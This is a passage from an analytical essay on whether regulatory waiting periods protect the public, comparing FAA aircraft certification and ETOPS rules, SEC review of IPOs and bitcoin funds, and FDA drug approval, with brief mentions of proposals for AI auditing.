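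The anti-ice system could overheat the front of the engine casing if pilots left it on in dry air, and pieces might then break off. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same system. In 2023 the FAA let those aircraft keep flying but told airlines to limit the system's use in dry air to five minutes. Boeing asked for permission to certify the 737-7 on similar terms, but withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. (Factory workers had failed to refit the bolts that held the panel. A type certificate approves the design, so a longer design review would not have caught this.) Passengers continued to fly in hundreds of aircraft with a known flaw while the FAA kept a new version with the same flaw on the ground. Under the model by Henry and colleagues, a regulator should require more confidence to approve a product than to leave it on the market. That is a reason for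 this double standard, but the 737-7's wait did little to protect anyone from the flaw.

The largest MAX, the 737-10, first flew in June 2021 and received its certificate on 20 October 2026. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), it is the first airliner to meet the Act's full requirements, and its programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The aircraft has an improved system for detecting false readings from the kind of sensor that failed in the two crashes.

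The 737-10's approval also set the deadlines for fitting similar protections to the rest of the MAX fleet. Airlines must modify the MAX aircraft they already fly by October 2029. Because that deadline depended on the 737-10's certificate, each year of delay to the 737-10, which had not yet entered service, also postponed a safety improvement on aircraft already carrying passengers.

The 777X, a larger version of the 777, is taking longer still. It first flew in January 2020 and had no certificate by late 2026. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that tests during this time showed an engine seal to be less durable than expected. GE found the cause, redesigned the part and began shipping engines with the new seal in the third quarter of 2026. This kind of wear appears only after an engine has run for a long time, which gives long testing an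 advantage it didn't have with the 787's batteries or MCAS. Boeing planned to put the aircraft into service in 2027, but in November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said certification was heading for another delay.

The FAA has also followed one of the NTSB's suggestions from the 787 investigation. According to a guide from Union College, it set up a board of technical advisers when it recertified the MAX after the crashes, and it has another for the 777X. It is too early to say whether the reformed process produces safer aircraft, because the 737-7 and 737-10 have no record in airline service.

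### Accident rates by generation and by age

The earliest jet airliners, such as the British Comet and the Boeing 707, had several fatal accidents per million flights. Jets designed around 1980, with computerised navigation, had a few per 10 million. The A320 family and the 737s that preceded the MAX have averaged about one per 10 million. Certification became more demanding over the same decades, but engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved. Some of the most important devices, such as the alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, were added to aircraft already in service. We therefore can't tell from these rates how much of the decline came from longer certification.

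Each generation also had its worst accident rates in its first years, when crews were inexperienced with it and faults were still emerging. The MAX is the most extreme modern case, with two fatal accidents in its first half a million flights. If it had been as safe as the 737s before it, the expected number would have been 0.05, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 800. But a poor start isn't inevitable, since the 787 was in service for almost 14 years before its first fatal accident, in India in June 2025.

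The Comet showed early on that a test can sometimes substitute for years in service. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, less than two years after the type entered service. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Within weeks the fuselage split open from metal fatigue, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

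Manufacturers now do fatigue tests on every new airliner, but the FAA can certify the aircraft before the tests finish. In that case, no aircraft in service may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. If the test has reached 20,000 flights, the busiest aircraft may make 10,000. Airlines can start using the aircraft years earlier, and fatigue problems should still appear in the test before they appear in service.

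### ETOPS, a wait measured in engine-hours

The rules for flying twin-engine airliners over oceans, known as ETOPS (originally "extended-range twin-engine operations"), apply the same idea to engines. If one engine fails, the pilots have to reach an airport using the other engine. In 1953, when airliners had unreliable piston engines, American regulators required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. That ruled out many direct ocean routes, so airlines flew those routes with three- or four-engine aircraft.

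Jet engines fail far less often than piston engines. In 1985 the FAA began to allow approved twin-engine jets to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, which opened most of the North Atlantic to them. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and issued general rules for going further in 2007. For each step, the aircraft, its engines and the airline all needed a good enough record in service.

| Maximum diversion | Introduced | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Usual experience of the airline |
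|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |

The shutdown rate covers every aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine, and that fleet normally needed at least 250,000 engine hours. At the rate allowed for 180 minutes, we would expect five shutdowns over 250,000 hours, which is enough for a rough estimate.

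A simple calculation shows why the permitted rate falls as the limit widens. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and D the longest diversion, both in hours. Either engine may fail first, and the other must then keep running for up to D hours. The chance of losing both is therefore at most about

2rT × rD = 2r²TD

On a seven-hour flight with r = 0.05 per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion, this risk is about 1 in 14 million. If the FAA had extended the diversion to three hours and left r unchanged, the risk would have risen to about 1 in 10 million. With a three-hour diversion and r = 0.02 per 1,000 hours, it falls to about 1 in 60 million, because the risk is proportional to the diversion time but to the square of the shutdown rate. The true risk is lower, since an aircraft spends only part of the flight at the maximum distance from an airport.

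The length of the ETOPS wait depends on how much the fleet flies. A twin-engine fleet needs 125,000 flight hours to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. Forty aircraft flying ten hours a day each would do this in about ten months, while ten aircraft would need almost three and a half years.

While the engines built up their record, passengers were also not exposed to the risk of one failing far from an airport. An engine failure over Ohio only inconveniences passengers, because an airport is always close, and engineers learn as much from it as from one in the middle of the Atlantic. The FAA could use this record because single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count and happen in safe conditions as well as dangerous ones. A regulator can't set up a similar scheme for a danger that gives no such warning signs, or that arises only in the situation the regulator is trying to avoid.

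### Why the 777 didn't have to wait

Under these rules, an airline would fly a new type of aircraft near land for a year or two before using it on the longest routes. Boeing designed the 777 for long ocean flights, and United Airlines, the plane's first customer, wanted to use it for those flights immediately. The FAA agreed to special conditions under which tests and analysis could replace the service record.

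Boeing and the engine manufacturers ran an engine on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights, including the starts, take-offs and shutdowns that wear an engine out. They also flew a 777 on 1,000 flights to imitate airline service, some with United's crews. On eight test flights, the aircraft flew for 180 minutes on one engine. Boeing connected the aircraft's systems in a laboratory to find faults in how they worked together. The companies also had to review the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft and show how the new design prevented each one.

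These tests couldn't measure the shutdown rate. Counting both engines of the test aircraft, they amounted to about 5,000 engine cycles. Even if no engine had failed, the upper bound would be 0.6 shutdowns per 1,000 cycles, or 30 times the permitted rate if we count a cycle as an hour. The FAA's confidence depended instead on tests in which engineers looked for specific causes of failure and concentrated the stresses most likely to bring them out. Service experience, by contrast, shows how often engines fail from all causes, including ones nobody has thought of.

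The FAA granted the 180-minute approval on 30 May 1995, and United carried its first passengers on the 777 eight days later. Twin-engine aircraft have since replaced four-engine aircraft on most ocean routes, and shutdown rates for modern engines are well below 0.01 per 1,000 hours. Independent failures of both engines have never caused a 777 to crash. However, the tests did not reveal every problem. In 1997 British Airways temporarily withdrew its 777s, which had engines from a different manufacturer, from its transatlantic routes because bearings in the engine gearboxes were wearing out.

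The most serious engine problem came in January 2008, when both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow. Ice had formed in the fuel system and blocked the flow to both. Everyone on board survived. Because one cause affected both engines, the multiplication in the ETOPS formula didn't apply, and a clean record on single-engine shutdowns would not have protected the plane. The 777 had been in service for more than 12 years, so a year or two of flying near land wouldn't have revealed the problem.

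### How hours flown become knowledge

Flying produces useful evidence only if someone records what goes wrong and tells everyone else. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

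The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to prevent a repetition. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Airlines and manufacturers must also report many kinds of mechanical failure, and the FAA needs those reports to calculate the shutdown rates for ETOPS.

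After an accident, the NTSB investigates to find the cause rather than to assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Aviation has some advantages over medicine here. Investigators usually have flight recorders and wreckage to examine, and airlines know how many hours each aircraft has flown, so analysts can calculate a failure rate without estimating how much the aircraft were used.

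The NTSB can only make recommendations. The FAA turns findings into airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or modify an aircraft, or to stop flying it. A directive can take effect at once, like the one that grounded the 787, or allow airlines months or years to comply.

The 737 MAX shows how much depends on how the regulator uses this power. Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if faulty sensor readings caused the nose to drop. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a permanent repair, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged that the new instructions made the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed to change the software, and let the aircraft keep flying. The Ethiopian crash came 132 days after the first. It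 killed all 157 people on board, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Regulators grounded the aircraft that month, and it stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020.

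## What do waiting periods for new securities protect against?

When an aircraft crashes, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. A bad investment is harder to recognise, because shares in an honest company can collapse while shares in a fraudulent one can rise for years. American waiting periods for new securities mostly give people time to read documents, and who reads them depends on the kind of security.

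### Who gets time to read

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. In the original law, the registration took effect automatically after 20 days unless the SEC brought a formal action to block it, according to Platt (2026). Platt is a law professor who wants SEC staff to stop reviewing initial public offerings (IPOs), which are companies' first sales of shares to the public. Congress meant the 20 days mainly to give investors and dealers time to study an offering before committing money, which they had often been unable to do.

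SEC staff soon began sending companies comments on their filings, a practice that Congress ratified in 1940. A company now normally adds a "delaying amendment" to its filing, which stops the 20-day clock until the staff are satisfied. Their first letter raises 40 to 60 points on average, and the whole exchange adds four or five months. Investors no longer get most of that time to study the filing, because they don't see it until the staff have examined it closely (*Make IPOs Great Again*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). A company can submit drafts confidentially and publish the filing as little as 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

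The staff's letters may also reach investors too late. The SEC keeps them private until 20 business days after a review ends. George Mason University's *Is the SEC slow-releasing market-moving information?* (2026) describes a study of 2,453 offerings by companies that already had shares on the market. The staff commented on 458 of these offerings. A company that moved quickly could start selling before investors had read the comments.

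A new kind of exchange-traded product, a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange, faces another wait if the exchange's rules don't cover it. The exchange has to propose a rule change, and the SEC must approve or refuse it within 240 days of publishing the proposal, according to Goodwin's *Crypto and Commodity-Based ETPs Poised to Boom* (2025). During that time, the agency and outside commenters consider whether the exchange could prevent fraud and manipulation.

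New futures contracts, which set a price now for a later sale, face almost no waiting period. Until 2000, an exchange needed permission to list one from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which asked whether the contract served an economic purpose such as insuring against price changes. An exchange can now certify a contract's legal compliance itself and start trading it on the next business day.

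| Product | Wait | What the wait could reveal | Who is looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares, under the 1933 rule | 20 days | Weaknesses in the company's filing | Investors and dealers |
| New shares, with staff comments | Four to five months for an IPO | Missing or unclear disclosures | SEC staff, then investors |
| New kind of exchange-traded product | Up to 240 days | Whether the exchange can police the market | The SEC and public commenters |
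| Self-certified futures contract | One business day | Very little before trading starts | The CFTC |

### Do the staff's comments help investors?

SEC staff do find real problems. Lowry, Michaely and Volkova found in *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process* that the staff's most common concern was revenue recognition, or when a company may count a sale as income. Investors didn't discover these problems on their own. When the staff were more worried about revenue, the company was more likely to withdraw its offering. If it went ahead, existing owners sold more of their shares and later returns were lower.

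The low returns suggest that the warning didn't fully reach the buyers, who still paid too much. Releasing the letters before the sale might help buyers more than another month of correspondence would.

Other research suggests that comments bring the price down. Alpha Architect's *The oversight role of regulators* summarises a study by Li and Liu of 659 IPOs. Companies that exchanged more letters with the SEC cut their offer prices further, and their shares did better in the long run. A lower offer price improves a buyer's return even if the company itself hasn't improved. If a share will eventually be worth $17, a buyer who pays $20 loses 15%, while one who pays $18 loses about 6%.

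The two studies measured different things, one a particular worry and the other the amount of correspondence. Both have the same selection problem as studies of drug reviews, because doubtful companies attract more questions. Platt reads the wider literature as showing no convincing benefit for IPO investors. Staff comments don't seem to reduce lawsuits, or the tendency of companies to sell their shares for less than the market will pay on the first day. But Platt accepts that staff add significant value when they review the regular reports of companies already on the market, which doesn't delay a sale.

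Some states used to go further than the SEC and could refuse an offering because they thought it a poor investment. In 1980 Massachusetts kept its residents out of Apple's IPO because it considered the shares too expensive. In 1996 Congress ended this kind of state review for shares listed on the main exchanges. The Apple decision was an expensive mistake for anyone who would have bought and kept the shares, but we can't judge from one case how many worthless offerings the states blocked.

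### The 2025 shutdown

The SEC normally reviews every IPO, so researchers usually have no unreviewed IPOs for comparison. The 2025 government shutdown, which lasted 43 days from 1 October to 12 November, created a small group of them. Companies filed more than 900 registration statements of all kinds during the shutdown, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025).

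During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the SEC approved no IPOs, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block*. Companies could have let their filings take effect automatically after 20 days, but they would have had to include the price and hope the market didn't move in the meantime. SEC staff relaxed this requirement on 9 October 2025, saying they would not recommend action against companies that left out certain pricing information, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025).

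IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025) listed eight companies that planned to go public without the staff's approval. The offerings with a stated size ranged from $60 million to $960 million, the largest being that of the travel-software company Navan. For four of the others, Renaissance Capital (2025) reported first-week gains of 67% for the diagnostics company BillionToOne and 15% for the drug developer Evommune, and losses of 6% for the aircraft maker Beta and 8% for the insurance-technology company Exzeo.

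The four companies gained 17% on average. The average first-day gain for all 2025 IPOs above $100 million was 25%, according to Renaissance Capital's review of the year. The difference means very little, since four companies is a small sample and other recent IPOs were falling that week. A large early gain means that the company sold its shares too cheaply, so it isn't a sign of good protection either.

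Navan did worst. Its shares later traded as low as $9.20, 63% below the $25 offer price, according to *Navan, Inc*, a notice from Glancy Prongay, a law firm that represents investors. A lawsuit alleges that Navan failed to disclose a 39% rise in its sales and marketing expenses, to $95 million, in the quarter ending 31 October 2025.

The missing review probably didn't make the difference. Navan had published its filing in September and was about to start presentations to investors when the shutdown began, according to IFR's *Navan to seek automatic IPO effectiveness* (2025). Companies usually deal with most of the staff's comments before that stage. The disputed quarter also ended at about the time the shares went on sale, so the staff couldn't have read that quarter's final accounts. Another six weeks would have let investors see those accounts, but by then the next quarter would have been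 under way.

Lawsuits are common after reviewed IPOs too. Platt cites a study in which investors brought class actions against 10% to 20% of companies that went public. At those rates, the chance that at least one of eight companies would be sued is between 57% and 83%. Share prices also fell after many reviewed offerings in 2025. IFR mentions the payments company Klarna, which went public in September, before the shutdown.

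The companies in the experiment also chose to take part. Semafor's *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public* reports that others, including the chipmaker Cerebras, withdrew their offerings rather than risk the SEC finding faults later. Those that went ahead remained liable for false statements, as the law firm Freshfields explained, and the SEC could still issue an order to stop a sale. The shutdown therefore removed the last part of the review for a few well-advised companies and left the other protections in place. The results show no sign of disaster, but eight offerings are too few to detect a modest increase in fraud.

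### Ten years without a bitcoin fund

Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss first tried to launch a fund holding bitcoin in 2013, according to Baker McKenzie's *DC Circuit Hands Victory to Grayscale and Future of Spot Bitcoin ETFs* (2023). The SEC refused that proposal and every later one for a "spot" fund, which holds bitcoin itself. Each time it found that the exchange had not met the legal standard for preventing fraud and manipulation. The 240-day limit applied to each decision, not to the product, so an exchange that was refused had to start again.

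Regulators had good reason to refuse at first. In 2013 most bitcoin trading took place on Mt. Gox, a poorly run exchange in Tokyo that collapsed the following February. American regulators had few ways to detect manipulation in such a market.

That changed after December 2017, when two Chicago exchanges began trading bitcoin futures. They certified the contracts themselves, so the CFTC did not have to approve them. The new market was regulated and produced a price record that analysts could compare with prices on bitcoin exchanges. Waiting had option value while that record was growing. But the evidence came from trading that another agency, the CFTC, had allowed with almost no delay, much as American drug regulators had once learned from patients in Europe.

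In 2021 the SEC allowed the sale of funds that held bitcoin futures but continued to refuse spot funds, which hold bitcoin itself. The investment company Grayscale wanted to turn its existing bitcoin trust into an exchange-traded fund. According to Ropes & Gray's *Court Grants Victory to Grayscale* (2023), an exchange proposed the change in autumn 2021, the SEC refused it in June 2022, and a federal appeals court overturned the refusal on 29 August 2023. The court found that the SEC had treated similar products differently without a good reason. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC, but the Agency's Significant Market Test* (2023) points out that the court did not reject the agency's test for manipulation.

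The SEC approved spot bitcoin funds in January 2024. It relied partly on its own analysis of prices from 2021 to 2023, which showed that the futures and spot markets moved closely together. It could have done much of that analysis earlier. The last part of the wait ended because Grayscale won in court, not because the agency had finished a test.

The SEC's September 2025 order on generic listing standards let exchanges list qualifying commodity and crypto funds without a separate decision on each. A fund can qualify if, for example, futures on the same asset have traded on a regulated exchange for at least six months. Like the ETOPS rules for twin-engine aircraft, this standard requires a record of use, but it measures that record in months rather than engine-hours, so six months of very light trading can be enough.

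### Where the investors went

While the SEC was refusing the funds, people could still buy bitcoin, and some bought shares in Grayscale's trust. In an ordinary exchange-traded fund, large dealers can exchange shares for the underlying assets, which keeps the share price close to the value of those assets. Grayscale's trust didn't allow this, and its shares typically traded well below the value of its bitcoin, according to Mondaq's *SEC Denial of Grayscale Bitcoin Fund Was Arbitrary and Capricious*. At the worst point, in December 2022, someone selling a share representing $100 of bitcoin got little more than $50. The refusals prolonged this discount, which largely disappeared when the trust became an exchange-traded fund.

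Others left their money with crypto exchanges. FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The SEC's delay was to blame for at most part of that loss, because an American bitcoin fund would have protected only people who would have used it instead of FTX. FTX's main exchange officially excluded Americans, and many customers wanted to borrow money or trade obscure tokens, which a plain bitcoin fund would not have let them do.

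The refusals also kept many people out of bitcoin altogether, because a fund would have drawn in savers who never opened an account with a crypto exchange. In the first year after the SEC approved the funds, investors put in about $35 billion, net of withdrawals. People who stayed out avoided a fall of more than three-quarters in bitcoin's price between November 2021 and November 2022. But the price rose from about $100 at the time of the 2013 application to about $46,000 at approval, so early buyers who held on would have made enormous gains.

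When investors can get around an approval requirement, whether it reduces harm depends on how many do so and how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose 100 people would buy an approved fund and lose an average of $10 each to fraud, or $1,000 in total. If the regulator refuses the fund and 40 of them go to an exchange where the average loss is $30, they lose $1,200. If only 20 go there, they lose $600, and the refusal has reduced total losses. Nobody has good enough figures to do this calculation for bitcoin.

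Slow reviews can also steer companies away from IPOs. Platt argues that businesses now have many other ways to raise money, so a longer review makes those alternatives more attractive. Some companies use the SEC's comments as a mark of quality while they look for a buyer for the whole company. Since a 2012 law allowed confidential filings, companies have withdrawn planned IPOs twice as often. Ordinary investors avoid the risk of owning shares in these companies but also miss any gains.

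### An approval agency for financial products

After the 2008 financial crisis, *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) proposed that nobody be allowed to sell a new financial product until an agency had judged it useful to society. The agency would ask whether people were likely to use the product more for hedging, which reduces the risks they already face, or for speculation, which adds to them.

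For example, a farmer and a flour mill can both reduce their risks by agreeing on a price for wheat before the harvest, while two gamblers can sign the same contract and increase theirs. The agency therefore couldn't judge a product from its wording alone and would have to predict who would use it.

Posner and Weyl would probably have approved crop futures. In a credit default swap, the seller receives regular payments and promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. Buyers who own the borrower's bonds can use a swap as insurance, but Posner and Weyl would have banned purchases by anyone else, which are bets on a default.

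They expect their agency to work more cheaply and quickly than the FDA, mostly using existing data instead of running anything like a clinical trial. It would therefore gain little by taking longer, but its predictions could depend heavily on its assumptions. Economists once estimated that securities linked to national income could be worth about $400 to each American as insurance against recessions. Another economist, Alp Simsek, assumed that investors would disagree about future growth as much as professional forecasters do. Under that assumption, they would speculate so much that the average welfare loss would be thousands of dollars.

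In *FDA for Financial Innovation*, the economist Cochrane (2012) objects that finance has no equivalent of a randomised trial or an agreed definition of success. After 400 years of trading in shares, people still can't agree which trades are speculation. Many products also begin as private agreements between two firms and gain other uses later, so the agency might have to judge a product before anyone knew what it was for.

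Cochrane similarly argues that if bank regulators take ten years to notice that a product helps banks avoid regulations, an approval agency can't be expected to predict it. Posner and Weyl's own history of stock options partly supports this objection. They think the agency they propose would have banned options at first, but wouldn't ban them now, because tax and banking rules have adapted and traders have learned to value them. The authorities learned much of this from seeing people use options, which an early ban would have prevented.

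Posner and Weyl accept that speculators could switch to older products or casinos, but argue that the extra trouble would discourage some of them. This is plausible when the substitute is merely less convenient, but less reassuring when it is more dangerous, as it was for bitcoin investors who used badly run exchanges.

### Harm that depends on the total

An approval agency might also have missed the main danger in the years before 2008. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that an agency set up in 1998 would not have understood the risk building up in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). Posner and Weyl mostly set this kind of systemic risk aside, though they expect it to fall if people speculate less.

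The difficulty is that a product can be safe in small amounts and dangerous in large ones. Suppose a company has capital C and sells default protection on debt worth V. In a crisis, a fraction d of that debt is lost, so the company owes dV. It can pay everyone only if

dV ≤ C, or V ≤ C/d

A company with $10 billion of capital can cover losses of 5% on at most $200 billion of protection. In a trial with only $4 billion of protection, it would owe $200 million in a crisis and could easily pay. At $400 billion it would owe $20 billion, twice its capital, and buyers who thought they were insured would receive half of what they were due. Some of them might then fail as well. The individual contracts are the same at either scale, so a small trial could include a severe crisis and still make the product look safe.

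A trial probably wouldn't include a crisis, though. If one occurs about once in 50 years, a five-year trial has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Posner and Weyl argue for approval before sale on the same grounds, that investors can go on making poor choices for decades before a crisis exposes them.

Defaults, like engine failures, can share a cause. Suppose an investment loses money only if ten mortgage bonds all default, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance of a loss is about 1 in 10 trillion if the defaults are independent, but 1 in 20 if one fall in house prices would make all ten default. Wider use of the product can add to this risk, because banks that feel insured buy more mortgage securities, which encourages more lending and pushes house prices higher before they fall.

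The American insurer AIG had sold protection on more than $400 billion of debt by mid-2008. When the value of that debt fell, its customers demanded more collateral than it could provide, and the government eventually committed about $180 billion to rescue it. According to Posner and Weyl, privately traded derivatives of all kinds grew from $95 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008, measured by the value of the assets they referred to rather than by what anyone stood to lose.

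Cochrane puts more of the blame on short-term debt, which lenders can refuse to renew as soon as they become nervous. Each lender that leaves gives the others a reason to leave. Short-term debt is centuries old, so an agency that reviewed only new products would never have considered it.

In the example of the company selling protection, a regulator could find the danger without a trial by comparing the total protection sold with the capital available to pay for it. Before 2008, regulators had no complete record of these private contracts. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required firms to report the contracts and moved many of them to clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. These rules let regulators watch the total while the products are in use, and can apply to products that have been on the market for decades.

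## Is it the slowness that protects, or what is done in the time?

Slow regulators prevented a disaster with thalidomide but missed a fault in the 787's batteries. To judge whether slowness itself helps, we need to know what each regulator does with the time. Regulators approve drugs on thinner evidence than the years of development suggest. According to Fortune (2017), most approval trials involve fewer than 1,000 patients, observed for six months or less.

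| | New drugs (FDA) | New airliners (FAA) | First share offerings (SEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator judges | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Whether the design meets the safety requirements | Whether the documents disclose enough |
| Typical time to a decision | 8 to 12 months of review, after up to nine years of human trials | Five to nine years | Four to five months |
| How much of it yields new evidence | Most of the trials, little of the review | The test phases; the 737-7 flew 686 test hours in eight years | None about how the business will perform |
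| Exposure before approval | About 1,500 patients for a long-term medicine | Hundreds to a few thousand flight hours | No public investors |
| How harm comes to light afterwards | Reports from doctors, patients and companies; follow-up studies, many unfinished | Compulsory failure reports, flight recorders, accident investigations | Falling prices, lawsuits, later accounts |
| How fast the product can be withdrawn | At once, but the first safety event comes after a median of 4.2 years | At once; the FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second battery failure | The SEC can stop a sale, but investors keep the shares they have bought |
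| Harm record | 32% of 222 products had a safety event within about 12 years; 3 were withdrawn | About 1 fatal accident per 10 million flights for the A320 family and earlier 737s; 2 in the MAX's first half million | Investors sue 10% to 20% of companies |

Time alone doesn't explain the bottom row. Including trials, a new drug can take at least as long as a new airliner to reach the market, yet about a third of new drugs later run into a safety problem.

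Who does the work also varies. Boeing's own engineers did much of the checking on the 787. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which proposes continuous outside evaluation of AI models, argues that aviation, medicine and financial auditing all rely on independent checks because companies have commercial reasons to play down problems. This overstates how independent the checks in aviation are.

### Why the harm records are hard to compare

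A crash, a boxed warning and a lawsuit are different kinds of harm, and even within one field, counting events can mislead. Benziodarone and Vioxx, for example, each count as one drug withdrawal. Benziodarone left the British market after 11 cases of jaundice. Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, in 2004 after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* cites an FDA scientist's estimate that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. According to the National Academies, a newly discovered danger doesn't show that someone was wrong to approve the drug, because nobody can know everything about a drug in advance.

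Converting everything into deaths wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators deliberately accept different risks. A cancer drug that kills one patient in 100 may be excellent if it cures 30, but the FAA would never accept that death rate for an airliner. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that uses such as emergency triage have no accident record on which to base such rates.

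Doubtful drugs take longer to review, and in Carpenter and Ting's model, firms also sort themselves before they apply. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and in each period it can apply, run another experiment or give up. Firms with the best private information and early results apply first, while those with weaker results keep testing or drop the product. A long development can therefore be a sign of a weaker product, even though the tests themselves are useful.

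A regulator can also draw opposite conclusions from the same amount of testing by different firms. Suppose tests are a heavy expense for a small firm. If it applies after brief testing, the regulator suspects that it stopped to save money and rejects many of its products, so few bad ones get through. If it has paid for long tests, the regulator infers that it is confident in its product and approves more readily, so more bad ones get through. Carpenter and Ting found support for this pattern in FDA approvals.

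Products that a regulator rejects leave no record of harm. Suppose one regulator receives 100 applications, 10 of them for harmful products, and approves them all. Another receives 100 applications, 46 of them for harmful products, rejects 40 of the harmful ones and approves the rest. In both cases, 10% of the approved products are harmful, even though the second regulator has kept 40 harmful products off the market.

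The drug studies have this gap. Carpenter and colleagues left out unapproved drugs, partly because the FDA doesn't consistently release data on them, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't see when regulators had rejected a drug. Researchers can observe what a rejected product does to ordinary users only if it goes on sale somewhere else, as practolol did.

Some of the harm that a regulator blocks in its own market occurs in another. Carpenter and Ezell point out that health insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. This keeps most patients within the regulated market, although many also take nutritional supplements. Investors don't need an insurer's consent to buy elsewhere. Some who couldn't buy a bitcoin fund lost money on an offshore exchange instead, and their losses didn't appear in the record of any product the SEC had approved.

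### What a sound comparison needs

To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to compare similar products that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their danger. They would need to know how much people used each product, search equally hard for harm in both groups, and separate the effects of testing and review. The best way would be a lottery in which, for example, the FDA gave two extra months of review to a randomly chosen half of its applications.

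But even a lottery would take decades to produce an answer. Suppose 32% of drugs have a safety event after an ordinary review, and the extra months reduce this to 24%. Researchers would need nearly 1,000 approved drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At its average pace since 1980, the FDA takes about 30 years to approve that many, and the last ones would then need a decade of follow-up.

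Drugs aren't randomly assigned to shorter or longer reviews, so the best evidence comes from review deadlines, which Congress set without any particular drug in mind. Carpenter and colleagues also repeated their analysis after matching drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The size of the effect varied with the method, but the drugs approved just before a deadline weren't significantly safer in any version. FDA staff dispute the finding, and matching can't account for doubts that reviewers didn't record.

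Patent offices provide a cleaner test of how hurry affects review, though not of whether it causes harm. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual American examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cut the time allowed for an application by 10% to 15%, until the most senior examiners had about half as long as the most junior. As their time shrank, the same examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Promotion changes other things too, but extra experience ought to make an examiner better at spotting invalid claims. Together with the deadline studies, this is fair evidence that cutting reviewers' time makes their work worse, but it doesn't show that reviewers who already have enough time would do better with more.

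Lags between countries are weaker evidence, but they can test whether it helps to have more patients to observe, which the deadline studies can't. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* found signs that it does. However, companies choose where to launch first, so the drugs may have differed in other ways.

The 2025 shutdown provides little evidence, although a lapse in review should in principle be better evidence than a lag, since a budget dispute in Congress has nothing to do with any company's accounts. About 73% of the filings set to take effect automatically were amendments to earlier ones, so many of the companies had probably already answered some of the SEC's comments. The previous long shutdown, in 2018–19, doesn't help either, because LexBlog (2025) counts only 23 such filings and identifies none that took effect.

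Changes in the rules are the weakest evidence, because governments often make them after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives three examples: a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, thalidomide, and an air crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Any rare disaster is likely to be followed by years without another, whether or not the rules change. If disasters strike at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in the next ten years is about 61%. Most new laws would appear to have worked even if they had done nothing.

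### When delay has bought safety

The evidence suggests that protection comes more from the work done during a delay than from its length. Delay has prevented harm when someone used the product while others watched, the results reached the decision-makers, the decision could still change, and the product stayed the same in the meantime.

Under ETOPS, regulators allowed twin-engine jets to fly longer ocean routes because of their record near land, which shows the value of monitoring aircraft in use. During the 787's long certification, by contrast, nobody repeated the crucial battery test under realistic conditions. People also have to look for the right danger. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

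The results must also reach the decision-maker. News that thalidomide caused birth defects reached the United States while the application was still pending. In a share offering, the investor makes the final decision, but the SEC may not publish its staff's comments until after the sale. Many important drug trials also go unreported, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

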